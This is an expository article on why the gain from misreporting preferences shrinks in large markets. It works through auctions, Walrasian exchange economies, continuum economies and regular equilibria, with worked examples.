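# Why the gain from misreporting preferences vanishes in large markets: asymptotic strategy-proofness, continuity and diverse preferences

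## What the result claims, and an auction that shows its conditions

An auction, exchange or matching system is asymptotically strategy-proof if the most that any participant can gain by misreporting preferences shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. The property is studied in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules for turning people's private information into collective outcomes. Economists have worked on it since the 1970s, first for the exchange of ordinary goods and later for bond auctions, the placement of new doctors in hospitals and the assignment of school seats. The usual explanation is that one participant among thousands can hardly move a price, and somebody who cannot move the price has no reason to lie about what the goods are worth to them. Either part of this explanation can fail, and most of the theory concerns the conditions under which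 both hold.

Asymptotic strategy-proofness is of interest because a rule under which nobody can ever gain by lying usually gives up something else that people want from it. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) points to a stark conflict between efficiency, truthful incentives and even minimal fairness in the simplest problems of handing out objects. Designers therefore often settle for incentives that become good enough in a large market. For example, *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (Highsmith, 2026) proposes an algorithm for matches that cannot wait, such as finding a foster home for an abused child, and describes it as asymptotically efficient, fair and strategy-proof.

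### Definitions

A mechanism is a rule that turns the participants' reports into an outcome for each of them. In an auction, the reports are bids, and a bidder's outcome is the goods she receives and the money she pays. In school assignment, the reports are rankings of schools, and a student's outcome is a seat. A participant's type is her preferences, which only she knows, and a report is truthful if it matches her type. Throughout this section, a participant cares only about her own outcome, and its value to her doesn't depend on other people's information.

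A mechanism is strategy-proof if, in a market of any size, truthful reporting is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others report. This standard is severe. Azevedo and Budish (2017) point out in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* that a mechanism violates it if even one participant can gain slightly by misreporting under one configuration of preferences.

Asymptotic strategy-proofness relaxes the standard by allowing a small gain. Measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A mechanism is asymptotically strategy-proof if

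for every ε > 0 there is a market size n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, every true type t, every false report t′ and every list of reports by the other n − 1 participants, reporting t′ instead of t gains at most ε.

The order of the quantifiers matters because n₀ may depend on ε but not on the types or the reports. A designer who knows n₀ can promise that no participant in a larger market will gain more than ε by misreporting, whatever the others report. A critic can refute the property by finding, for some fixed ε, ever larger markets in which some list of reports lets a participant gain more than ε. Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, use a version for allocating objects without money, where participants only rank the objects. In this version, a lie may raise a participant's chance of getting one of her k favourite objects, for any k,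 by at most an amount that tends to zero as the market grows.

Under both definitions, a lie is evaluated ex post, against the others' actual reports, as if the participant had seen them before choosing her own. The interim view is less strict because it uses a probability distribution over the others' reports, so a lie counts as profitable only if the participant gains from it on average. Azevedo and Budish base their criterion, strategy-proofness in the large, on the interim view, and a later section explains it.

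The empirical distribution is the share of participants who made each possible report. If 60 of 100 bidders bid $1 and the rest bid $2, it puts 0.6 on $1 and 0.4 on $2. In an anonymous mechanism, a participant's outcome depends only on her own report and the empirical distribution, so it does not matter which people bid $2.

### Where the gain from a lie comes from

Take a participant of type t in an anonymous mechanism who considers reporting t′. Let F be the empirical distribution if she tells the truth and F′ the distribution if she lies. The two differ by one report in n. Write U(r, F) for the utility that she, with her true preferences, would get from the outcome that goes to somebody who reports r when the distribution is F. Her gain from the lie is U(t′, F′) − U(t, F). Adding and subtracting U(t′, F) gives

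gain = [U(t′, F) − U(t, F)] + [U(t′, F′) − U(t′, F)].

The left bracket is the gain from misreporting with the aggregate held fixed. It compares two outcomes available at the same prices, and it is the entire gain for a price-taker, a participant who treats prices (or whatever statistic plays their role) as unaffected by her own report. It also measures envy, since it is positive exactly when she would prefer what the mechanism gives to people who report t′. The right bracket is the gain from changing the aggregate. Both of its terms use the same false report, and only the distribution differs.

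Azevedo and Budish use this split in its interim form, averaging over everything the others might report. The gain from moving the aggregate then depends on how much her lie changes the probability of each possible empirical distribution. They prove that this influence shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n when the others' reports are independent draws from a distribution with full support, meaning that every possible type has positive probability.

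Ex post, there is no averaging over the other participants' reports, so the bound on the gain has to come from continuity. If one of n participants changes their report, the share of participants making any given report shifts by at most 1/n. If utility changes by at most L times the shift in the shares, the gain from moving the aggregate is at most L/n. Theorems on particular markets use their own versions of this continuity condition. Liu and Pycia call a mechanism regular if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that whenever a fraction of participants below δ change their reports, the chances of anybody who did not change move by less than ε. A single participant is a fraction 1/n of the market, which falls below any δ once n is large enough.

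Regularity can fail in a very large market. Liu and Pycia give the example of an object with a single copy that only two participants want. Under Random Priority, in which participants choose in a random order, each of the two gets the object half the time if both rank it first. If one of them ranks something else first, the other is certain to get the object. Millions of other participants make no difference, because only these two compete for it.

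The argument for honesty in large markets thus has two premises: misreporting brings no gain when the aggregate is held fixed, and the gain from moving the aggregate vanishes as the market grows.

### The lowest-winning-bid auction

An auction shows how the premises work. Each of n bidders wants one of k identical units and can bid any amount of money. The k highest bidders win, with a lottery among tied bids where necessary, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. The US Treasury uses this kind of pricing rule, though its bidders can buy many units. According to TreasuryDirect's *Additional Auction Related FAQs*, all successful bidders pay the price that corresponds to the last accepted rate of return, and the Treasury has sold its marketable securities this way since November 1998.

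When the aggregate is held fixed, the price stays at p and a bidder cannot gain by misreporting her value. If she values a unit above p, she wants to buy at that price, and her truthful bid wins. If she values it below p, she does not want to buy, and her truthful bid loses.

A winner may still profit by moving the price. Any winner, including the highest bidder, can lower her bid until it is just above the highest losing bid. She still wins, but hers is now the lowest winning bid, so the price falls from the k-th highest bid to just above the (k+1)-th. A loser cannot gain by lying, because to win she would have to outbid the k-th bidder and pay at least that bidder's bid, which is no lower than her own value. A lie can therefore gain at most the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th bids.

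Charging the highest losing bid instead would remove the problem, because a winner's bid would then determine whether she wins but not what she pays. Cramton, Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues (2011), in *Discrete Clock Auctions*, note that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under that rule when each bidder wants one unit, whereas the lowest-winning-bid rule gives bidders a reason to shade, or bid below their value. The lowest-winning-bid rule is more useful here because the most a bidder can gain by shading is the gap between the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid, and the size of that gap depends on how the bidders' values are spread.

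**Values spread evenly.** Suppose the values are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and everyone else bids truthfully. The n values divide the interval into n + 1 pieces. By symmetry, the pieces have the same average length, so the expected gap is 1/(n + 1) for any k, or about 0.01 with 100 bidders and 0.001 with 1,000. Large gaps are also rare. The probability that the gap exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ, so with 100 bidders the gap exceeds 0.1 in about 3 of every 100,000 auctions.

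Even these figures overstate the temptation, because a winner can collect the whole gap only if she knows the highest losing bid. A bidder with value v who knows nothing beyond the uniform distribution does best to bid v(n − k)/(n − k + 1). With 100 bidders, 50 units and a value of 0.5, she shades by about 0.01. Her expected gain is only about 0.0004, since the shading now and then costs her a unit that she would have been glad to buy. (What happens when everybody shades at once is a question about equilibrium, which Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, and Burkett and Woodward (2020), in *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule*, study and which a later section takes up.)

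Now suppose exactly k bidders have value 1 and all the others have value 0. If everyone bids truthfully, the price is 1 and the winners get no surplus. If one of the winners bids 0.01 instead, she still wins because everyone below her bid 0, and the price for all k winners drops to 0.01, so she gains 0.99. Such a list of reports exists at every market size, and the gain is always 0.99, so the auction is not asymptotically strategy-proof.

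Bidders who want several units can also lower the price by asking for fewer. Azevedo and Budish describe an auction with two units for sale per bidder, in which all the other bidders offer $100 apiece for two units. If the remaining bidder also asks for two, demand exactly equals supply and the price is $100, but asking for only one brings the price down to zero.

**Values set by a coin.** Finally, let n be even, let k = n/2, and let each bidder's value be 0 or 1, decided by her own toss of a fair coin. Suppose a bidder with value 1 bids 0.01. If fewer than k − 1 of the others have value 1, the price is 0 and she wins with either bid. If k or more of them do, the price is 1 when she is truthful, so her surplus is zero with either bid. The lie changes her surplus only when exactly k − 1 of the others have value 1, and then she gains 0.99.

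The probability of that event is the number of ways to choose n/2 bidders out of n, divided by 2ⁿ, which is approximately √(2/(πn)). It is about 0.08 at n = 100 and 0.025 at n = 1,000. The expected gain is almost equal to this probability. It goes to zero, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many bidders.

Coin tossing also explains why one report loses its influence. Changing a single toss changes the number of heads by one. With 10 tosses, the count is exactly five about a quarter of the time, so one toss often decides whether heads reach half. With 1,000 tosses, the likely counts spread over several dozen numbers, so the chance of any particular count is small. The fair coin is close to the worst case for k = n/2. If each bidder instead has value 1 with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly half have value 1 is about 0.01 with 100 bidders and around 3 in 100 billion with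 1,000.

The speed at which influence disappears depends on the pricing rule as well as on the values. Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, study a seller with a unit for every bidder who sets the price that would earn the most revenue from the bids received. They ask by what fraction one bidder can expect to push that price down when the others bid truthfully. For a class of value distributions that includes the uniform and the exponential, their upper bound falls slightly more slowly than 1/√n. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded interval that starts above zero, it falls slightly more slowly than 1/n^(1/3). (Both bounds are for a version of the rule that will not pick a price from among the very highest bids.)

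Deng and colleagues also observe that the proof by Azevedo and Budish relies on a finite list of possible values, with bids confined to the same list. In the coin example, where every value is 0 or 1, this restriction would rule out the profitable lie, a bid of 0.01. A bidder could then lie only by bidding 0, which ties with all the other bids of 0 and leaves the bidder dependent on the lottery.

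### Size, continuity, diversity and information

In these examples, adding bidders only reduces each report's share of the total to 1/n. A small shift in the total produces a small change in the price only if the price is continuous at that point. It is discontinuous when exactly k values are high, so the price falls from 1 to nearly 0 however small the shift.

Diverse preferences can supply the continuity. When values lie close together all along the interval, there is always another bid just below the k-th, so the price can't fall far. But it matters where the values are spread. In another example from Azevedo and Budish, again with two units for sale per bidder, each of the other bidders wants two units and is equally likely to offer $100 or $200 for each. At any price up to $100 every bidder wants two units, so total demand is certain and equals supply. Asking for one unit still brings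 the price from $100 to zero with high probability. If the others instead report wanting four units at $100 or four units at $25, with equal chances, it becomes uncertain whether demand at $100 will cover supply. There are still only two kinds of bidder, but the probability that a single bidder decides the price now tends to zero.

That last protection depends on bidders not knowing the other bids, and the price can still jump as much as before. In the coin example with 100 bidders, a bidder who saw the other bids before making her own could gain nearly the full value of a unit about 8 times in 100. A bidder who knows only the coin has an average gain of 0.08. With 1,000 bidders, the informed bidder has this opportunity less often, but the gain is just as large when she does. An auctioneer who leaks the bids therefore removes a protection that a larger market cannot replace unless the bids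 also lie close together around the price.

A jump in outcomes is harmful only if a participant can use it to her advantage. Random Priority is strategy-proof at every market size, even when two people want the only copy of an object. One of them can drastically change the other's chances by lying, but she gains nothing from it.

Continuity is not enough on its own either, because it concerns only the gain from moving the aggregate. In a pay-as-bid auction the k highest bidders win, as before, but each winner pays her own bid. Let values be uniform between 0 and 1, let half as many units as bidders be on sale, and let the others bid truthfully. The lowest winning bid will be close to 0.5, and one bidder can barely move it. A bidder with value 1 who bids truthfully pays 1 and gains nothing. If she bids 0.55 in a market of 1,000, she wins more than 99 times in 100 and gains 0.45 each time she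 wins. She benefits from misreporting even if she takes the cutoff as given. Azevedo and Budish make the same point for bids in whole steps, where anyone whose value is more than one step above the limiting price does better to bid one step above that price. In a larger market the cutoff is more predictable, so she can bid closer to it, and her gain rises towards 0.5.

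## The first theorem: price-taking in large exchange economies, 1972 to 1976

The first general theorem about incentives in large markets concerns exchange economies, where traders can sell goods as well as buy them, unlike the bidders in the previous section. Each trader starts with an endowment, a bundle of goods she already owns, and gives up part of it for goods she would rather have. Prices determine what her endowment is worth, and her demand is the bundle she likes best among those she can afford with that sum. Prices clear the market if total demand for each good equals the quantity that exists. Economists call such prices, together with the resulting trades, a Walrasian equilibrium, after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras.

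The Walrasian mechanism computes these prices from traders' reported preferences. An auctioneer finds prices that clear the market for the reported preferences, and each trader receives the bundle she would demand at those prices if her report were true. Endowments are public, so a trader can lie only about her preferences. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, argues that this mechanism is worth studying because economists use it as a stylised model of real markets and market designers routinely run mechanisms that choose or approximate its prices.

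A price-taker never gains by lying to the Walrasian auctioneer, however many traders there are. A truthful report gets her the best bundle she can afford at the given prices, and a false report can only get her a bundle from the same affordable set. So of the two premises behind honesty in large markets, the one about a fixed aggregate always holds here, and any gain from lying depends on how far one report can move the prices.

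### Hurwicz's result of 1972

For a long time economists regarded lying about preferences as mainly a problem of public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, traces the worry to Paul Samuelson, who remarked that self-interested consumers would not honestly reveal how much they value a public good. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that the problem also arises with private goods. According to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, he had started from a debate about whether a central authority in a planned economy could uncover information dispersed among many people and use it well.

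Hurwicz proved that no mechanism for an exchange economy with finitely many traders is at once strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational. Efficiency means that no reallocation could make one trader better off without making another worse off, and individual rationality means that no trader ends up worse off than with her endowment. Walrasian equilibria have both properties, so the Walrasian mechanism cannot be strategy-proof. Azevedo and Budish call Hurwicz's theorem perhaps the earliest negative result of its kind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared, credits the same work with introducing incentive compatibility, which let economists include participants' self-interest in the analysis of mechanisms.

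A designer could insist on exact strategy-proofness, but would lose a lot of efficiency. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson later proved that, under some further conditions, the only strategy-proof and individually rational rules make people trade in fixed proportions. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain why. If the terms of trade depended on how much people want to trade, people could get better terms by overstating or understating that amount. So the terms can depend only on whether somebody wants to buy or sell, and the resulting inefficiency does not disappear in large economies.

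### One false report among 2m traders

Suppose m traders each own one unit of good x and m others each own one unit of good y. All of them have utility √(xy), which leads them to spend half their wealth on each good. Let p be the price of x in units of y. An owner of x has wealth p, so she keeps half her x and exchanges the rest for p/2 units of y. An owner of y has wealth 1 and buys 1/(2p) units of x. If everyone is truthful, the market clears at p = 1 and every trader ends up with half a unit of each good and a utility of 0.5.

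Now let one x-owner report that she would spend a share a of her wealth on x. She then keeps a units of it. The other x-owners keep half a unit each, and m units exist in total, so the market for x clears if

a + (m − 1)/2 + m/(2p) = m, which gives p = m/(m + 1 − 2a).

With a above 1/2 she holds back some of her x, and its price rises above 1. She ends up with a units of x and (1 − a)p units of y. Her true utility from this bundle is

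√(a(1 − a)m/(m + 1 − 2a)),

and it is highest at a = (m + 1 − √(m² − 1))/2.

| Traders on each side (m) | Best report (a) | Price of x | Gain over the truthful 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 1 | extremely high | almost 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 1.155 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.005 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 1.00005 | 0.000006 |

With one trader on each side, the lie is extremely profitable. The owner of y spends half a unit of y on x whatever the price, so the owner of x can get that half unit for very little x. With ten traders on each side, an owner of x has hardly any of this power.

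To see why the gain falls so fast, let a = 1/2 + d, where d is the size of the lie. Driving up the price adds about d/(2m) to the liar's utility, but the lie also leaves her with more x and less y than she would choose at that price, which lowers her utility by about d². Her net gain, d/(2m) − d², is largest at d = 1/(4m), where it equals 1/(16m²). The net gain is positive whenever d is between 0 and 1/(2m), so some lie always helps, but in a large economy only very small lies do, and they help very little. With ten times as many traders, the largest gain is about a hundredth as big.

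### The theorem of 1976

The two-good economy has convenient preferences and a single equilibrium. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, drop both assumptions. They measure how much utility a trader gains by exploiting her influence on prices, as a monopolist would, instead of announcing her true demand. Her true demand is generally not her best announcement, but her gain from misreporting tends to zero as the number of traders grows if the economy grows by replication, or if the sequence of economies converges to one at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous.

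Replication means adding exact copies of the original traders, as happens in the example when m increases. The continuity condition concerns the rule that assigns equilibrium prices to economies. Because an economy may have several equilibrium prices, this rule yields a set of them and is called a correspondence. Two economies count as close if their traders' preferences and endowments have nearly the same distribution. The correspondence is upper hemicontinuous at an economy E if all equilibrium prices of economies close to E are close to equilibrium prices of E. It is lower hemicontinuous at E if, for each equilibrium price of E, every economy close enough to E has an equilibrium price nearby. Continuity requires both. With well-behaved preferences, upper hemicontinuity holds quite generally, but lower hemicontinuity fails when a slight change in the economy makes one of its equilibria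 disappear.

The reasoning starts with a sequence of truthful economies that approaches E. A lie changes one report among n, so the economy the auctioneer sees also approaches E. By upper hemicontinuity, the price that results from the lie is close to some equilibrium price p of E. By lower hemicontinuity, the truthful economy also has an equilibrium price close to p. Whatever the liar reported, she receives a bundle she can afford at the price that results, so she does no better than if she had taken that price as given and chosen freely. The best a trader can do at given prices changes only slightly when the prices change slightly, so her lie gains her almost nothing over the truthful equilibrium near p.

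The argument does not need lower hemicontinuity under replication. Copying every trader k times leaves the mix of traders unchanged, so the truthful economy has the same equilibrium prices, including p, at every size.

The last steps use the fact that a price-taker wants to be honest. Where that isn't true, a large number of participants can strengthen the incentive to lie. Thomson gives the example of public goods, where a consumer who loses her influence over how much the community provides does best to understate her interest and let others pay. Roberts proved in a companion paper of 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no mechanism for public goods has the limiting property that he and Postlewaite had found for private ones.

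The theorem doesn't say how fast the gain tends to zero, so a designer can't tell from it whether a hundred traders are enough. Watt also observes that its continuity condition is hard to check, because it concerns equilibrium prices rather than the preferences that produce them. He uses the slope of demand instead. If there is one good besides money, and the slope of every buyer's demand curve is bounded away from zero, then total demand becomes more responsive to price as buyers join. One report shifts total demand by a limited amount, so a price change of order 1/n is enough to offset that shift.

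### How one report can make the price jump

Several equilibria can spoil this picture in a market of any size. Consider another two-good economy, and suppose that the excess demand for x per trader, demand minus the quantity that exists, is

0.1(p − 1)²(3 − p).

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that traders with ordinary preferences can generate excess demand curves of almost any shape, including this one over the relevant range of prices. Excess demand is zero at p = 1 and p = 3. The curve crosses from positive to negative at p = 3, but only touches zero at p = 1 and is positive on both sides.

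Suppose the auctioneer picks the price 1 when everyone is truthful. An x-owner with the preferences of the earlier example then has a utility of 0.5. If she reports a = 0.51, she keeps an extra hundredth of a unit at every price. This makes excess demand positive at every price below 3, including 1, so the equilibrium at 1 disappears. The only price that clears the market is now just above 3, and her utility rises to about 0.87. In an economy with a million copies of every trader, her extra hundredth of a unit raises excess demand per trader by far less. But the price still jumps, because even a tiny increase removes an equilibrium where the curve touches zero without crossing it.

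This doesn't contradict the theorem for replicated economies, because 3 was already an equilibrium price when everyone told the truth. Thomson points out that Postlewaite and Roberts implicitly treat traders as optimists, who compare the best result of a lie with the best truthful equilibrium. Our x-owner gains nothing relative to that equilibrium, but she gains a great deal relative to the price the auctioneer would actually have chosen. No single equilibrium would satisfy all the optimists, since sellers of x prefer a price of 3 and buyers prefer 1.

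A sensible rule for choosing among equilibria helps in less fragile cases. Herves Beloso and Moreno García (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, let prices change by the smallest amount that restores equilibrium. If the curve crosses zero cleanly at the initial price, one report in a large economy shifts the crossing only slightly, and the rule selects the shifted crossing. In the example above, there is no nearby crossing to select. The next section explains how often economies have such fragile equilibria and why diverse preferences make them rare.

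The problem is worse if the economies are not replicas, because a trader can then gain a fixed amount over every truthful equilibrium. Watt gives an example with N buyers, N units of a good, and money. All buyers but one want a single unit and value it at 1. The remaining buyer demands 2 − p units at any price p up to 2. If she is truthful, the only market-clearing price is 1, and she buys one unit with a surplus of 0.5. If she claims to want one unit and to value it at a tiny amount, the price must fall to that amount or less before all N units sell. She still gets one unit, but her surplus rises to nearly 1.5, however large N is.

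As N grows, demand per buyer approaches exactly one unit at every price below 1, which equals the supply per buyer. In the limiting economy, every price between 0 and 1 therefore clears the market. Lower hemicontinuity fails because none of the truthful economies has an equilibrium price near, for example, 0.5. It also fails in the auction in which exactly k bidders have value 1.

Postlewaite and Roberts gave an example of their own in which the gain persists. Thomson describes it as a sequence of economies in which one trader can secure a fixed gain in utility with the same false report at every size. Each trader's preferences are well behaved, but they combine in a peculiar way. Postlewaite and Roberts's theorem therefore falls short of asymptotic strategy-proofness, which makes no exception for such combinations of reports.

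### Johansen's comment

In October 1977 the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen published a short reply, *Price-Taking Behavior* (Johansen 1977). He accepts the theorem as a possible justification for assuming that people in large markets take prices as given, but argues that it complements other approaches rather than replacing them. Showing that a system of price-takers is viable requires examining every feasible way of departing from price-taking, and Johansen proposes a taxonomy of these departures. Postlewaite and Roberts had examined one trader who departs alone.

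Traders can also act together. Suppose that a share s of the x-owners in the original two-good economy agree to report the same a. The price becomes 1/(1 + s(1 − 2a)), which does not depend on m. A cartel of one x-owner in ten therefore has the same influence in an economy of twenty million traders as a single x-owner has in an economy of twenty. Its best report is again 0.525, and each member again gains 0.0006. If half of the x-owners join, each member gains 0.018. Growers sometimes act on this scale. Herves Beloso and Moreno García mention coffee growers in Brazil and cherry growers in Spain's Jerte Valley, who throw away part of the crop to raise prices.

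The theorem still helps explain why a cartel needs some way to hold its members to their agreement. In a large economy, a member who breaks the agreement and reports truthfully barely affects the price, so she benefits from the price increase the others produced without distorting her own consumption. Compared with the outcome when everyone reports truthfully, she gains about twice as much as the loyal members. Johansen's objection therefore doesn't remove the individual trader's incentive to report truthfully.

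Misreporting can still matter in large economies when all traders do it at once, even without any agreement. Thomson studies reports that form a Nash equilibrium, in which each trader's report is a best reply to all the others, and proves that these equilibria need not approach the Walrasian outcome as the economy is replicated. In the two-good economy, his construction allows an equilibrium for every m in which each x-owner sells a quarter of a unit at price 1, instead of the half unit she would sell if she reported truthfully. All traders then get a utility of about 0.43, compared with 0.5 under honest reporting.

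Millions of traders, each with no apparent influence, can keep up such damaging lies because the false reports remove the smoothness on which the theorem depends. The reports make reported supply and reported demand almost coincide over a range of prices, and more closely as m grows. A trader who changes her report therefore still moves the price about as much as if she faced a single partner, and Thomson notes that a trader who reverted to the truth would lose a definite amount. If everyone else is honest, the curves cross cleanly and honesty is very nearly a best reply. Honest and false reporting can thus each sustain themselves, but the 1976 theorem covers only honest reporting.

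In a 2018 paper with Schmeidler, Postlewaite calls it a serious defect of the mechanism that its Nash equilibria can be far from the Walrasian outcome, even though traders in large economies usually gain little by deviating. One remedy is to restrict traders' beliefs about each other, since these equilibria require each trader to expect a very particular pattern of reports. Jackson and Manelli (1994), in *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies*, show that under certain restrictions on these beliefs, the outcome in a sufficiently large economy is nearly competitive even if traders do not report truthfully.

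## Continuum economies and the smoothing effect of diverse preferences, 1979 to 1998

The theorem of 1976 does not cover economies in which one report can make the price jump. Economists also studied the opposite case, in which a single report has no effect at all. This happens in a continuum economy, an idealised market with infinitely many traders, each like one point on a line. The traders together have a definite total demand, but no single trader contributes anything to it. Robert Aumann introduced such economies into the theory of exchange in 1964. Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, quotes Aumann's comparison with fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a liquid as continuous because they could not solve the equations for each particle.

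### Exact honesty in a continuum

In a continuum economy, one trader's lie does not change the empirical distribution of reported preferences, so it does not change prices under the Walrasian mechanism. She therefore cannot gain by lying, and the mechanism is exactly strategy-proof. It is also efficient and individually rational. Hurwicz had shown that no mechanism can have all three properties in an economy with two traders.

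Peter Hammond proved a more general result in 1979. *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond 2004) explains that a mechanism in a continuum economy is strategy-proof exactly when each trader in effect chooses freely from a menu that does not depend on her type. The proof starts with the set of bundles a trader could obtain by making different reports. If the mechanism is strategy-proof, a truthful report gets her the bundle she likes best in this set, so the set is her menu. Conversely, if she always receives her favourite item from a fixed menu, no lie can get her anything better.

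Market prices define one such menu and an income tax schedule another, so a continuum allows many strategy-proof mechanisms. Far fewer are also immune to people trading on the side. Suppose a buyer of x units pays a fee of x². She pays 4 for two units, but if a friend buys one of them for her, the fees total only 2. Hammond gives conditions under which a mechanism immune to such deals must charge the same price per unit for any quantity of a tradeable good.

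Requiring efficiency also narrows the choice of mechanisms. Paul Champsaur and Guy Laroque corrected Hammond's 1979 result on which strategy-proof mechanisms are efficient by adding a missing regularity assumption. Their 1982 paper, *A Note on Incentives in Large Economies*, gives conditions under which anonymous and efficient mechanisms in a continuum lead to competitive allocations.

An example based on one of Hammond's shows why some such condition is necessary. Half the traders are scholars, who like to spend 8/9 of their wealth on books and the rest on finery. The other half are spendthrifts, who like to spend only 2/11 on books. Everybody starts with five books and five units of finery. The mechanism gives each scholar eight books and one unit of finery, and each spendthrift two books and nine units of finery. Nobody prefers the other type's bundle, so nobody gains by lying, and no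 further exchange could benefit both types. But at the implied price of one book per unit of finery, a scholar's bundle is worth 9 and a spendthrift's is worth 11. The mechanism thus transfers wealth from scholars to spendthrifts, whereas the Walrasian mechanism would leave everyone with a bundle worth 10.

This redistribution would no longer be strategy-proof if there were also traders with every taste in between. Wealth would have to rise from 9 to 11 somewhere along the range of tastes, and a trader at that point could claim to like finery slightly more than she does. The extra wealth would be roughly proportional to the size of her lie, while the harm from getting a slightly wrong mix of goods would be proportional to its square, so a small enough lie would benefit her. Champsaur and Laroque's corrections therefore require the set of possible types to be connected, so that any type can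 change gradually into any other. Under this and some technical assumptions, an anonymous mechanism in a continuum that is both efficient and strategy-proof must be Walrasian.

### Why exact honesty may not survive in finite markets

Even if honesty is exactly optimal in a continuum, it may not be even approximately optimal in large finite markets. In the earlier lowest-winning-bid auction, there are exactly as many bidders with value 1 as units for sale, and all other bidders have value 0. At every finite size, a winner who bids 0.01 lowers the price from 1 to 0.01 and gains 0.99. In a continuum, the same bid leaves the share of bids at 1 unchanged, so the price stays at 1 and she loses her unit.

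Mas-Colell and Vives (1993), in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, prove the missing limit theorem for continuous mechanisms, showing that behaviour in large finite markets approaches behaviour in the continuum. In their model, each trader's type is drawn independently from a distribution. The designer and the traders know this distribution, but each trader knows only her own type. In a large enough finite economy, any equilibrium of the mechanism is very likely to be close to an equilibrium of the continuum economy.

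Their counterexample shows what can go wrong without continuity. Traders' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The designer wants a trader of type a to receive 1 − 2a units of the first good and give up the same amount of the second. If 1 − 2a is negative, the trade runs in the other direction. If the trades based on the reported types do not balance, the designer takes the shortfall from traders whose reported type is more common than it should be.

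In a continuum, this charge rules out bad equilibria. If everyone claimed to be of type 1, any trader could escape the charge by claiming a rarer type. In a finite market, however, every reported type is more common than the known distribution predicts, because even a type that only one of N traders reports has a share of 1/N, whereas the distribution gives each exact type a probability of zero. Everyone therefore pays the same charge and cannot avoid it by switching to another type. Mas-Colell and Vives construct preferences for which all traders claiming type 1 is then an equilibrium, even in very large markets. Each trader gives up a unit of the first good and receives nothing for it.

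### How differences between people smooth demand

An individual buyer's demand is usually discontinuous. People buy one car or none, and a small change in price can make somebody switch. Suppose each buyer wants one season ticket and buys it if the price is no higher than her switching price. If everybody's switching price is 1, average demand drops from one ticket to none as the price rises above 1. If the switching prices are instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, average demand at any price p in that range is 1.5 − p. Each buyer still switches abruptly, but raising the price by 0.01 within that range makes only one buyer in a hundred stop buying.

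Clumps in the switching prices make demand jump when the price changes slightly. Gaps between them make the price jump when the reports change slightly, as in the lowest-winning-bid auction.

Differences in wealth can also smooth demand, even if buyers all have the same tastes. Suppose everyone buys a car if it costs no more than a third of their wealth. If everyone has a wealth of 30, they all stop buying when the price passes 10. If wealth is spread evenly between 20 and 60, 75 per cent buy at a price of 10, and the share falls smoothly as the price rises.

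Dierker, Dierker and Trockel prove a general theorem of this kind in *Continuous Mean Demand Functions Derived from Non-Convex Preferences*. They allow people to prefer either of two bundles to any mixture of them, which makes individual demand jump. They show that, for a large set of smooth utility functions, average demand is still continuous if wealth has a probability density, so that no positive share of people has exactly the same wealth.

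At given prices, people with the same preferences but different wealth may be indifferent between two bundles at some level of wealth. Extra money usually adds more utility near one bundle than near the other, so somebody slightly richer chooses the first bundle and somebody slightly poorer chooses the second. Such ties occur only at isolated levels of wealth, which have no weight in a distribution with a density. Average demand is therefore unambiguous at every price, and continuity follows by a standard argument.

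The difficult case is when extra money adds exactly the same utility at both bundles. Dierker and colleagues then compare how quickly the marginal utility of money changes at each bundle, and if necessary how quickly that rate changes, and so on. They show that for most utility functions, at least one of these rates differs between the bundles. Diverse preferences, as opposed to diverse wealth, become important for a stronger property than continuity, which is that average demand has a well-defined slope at every price.

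### Regular equilibria

Even when demand has a slope everywhere, one report may make the price jump. In the earlier example, excess demand per trader is 0.1(p − 1)²(3 − p), a smooth curve that touches zero at p = 1 without crossing it. An equilibrium is regular if the excess demand curve has a nonzero slope there. (With more than two goods, the matrix of slopes must have an inverse.) The equilibrium at p = 3 is regular, with a slope of −0.4. If false reports raise excess demand per trader by a small amount h, the price there rises by about h/0.4. At p = 1 the slope is zero, so the same formula would require dividing by zero.

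An economy is regular if all its equilibria are regular. Most economies are regular, because even a tiny change usually removes a fragile equilibrium. If the whole curve moves down by 0.0001, it crosses zero at about 0.978 and 1.022 instead of touching zero at 1. If it moves up, the equilibrium at 1 disappears and only a regular one just above 3 remains. Córdoba and Hammond prove that, for any number of goods, almost every small change of a suitable kind in the traders' endowments makes an economy regular. A regular economy also stays regular if it changes slightly.

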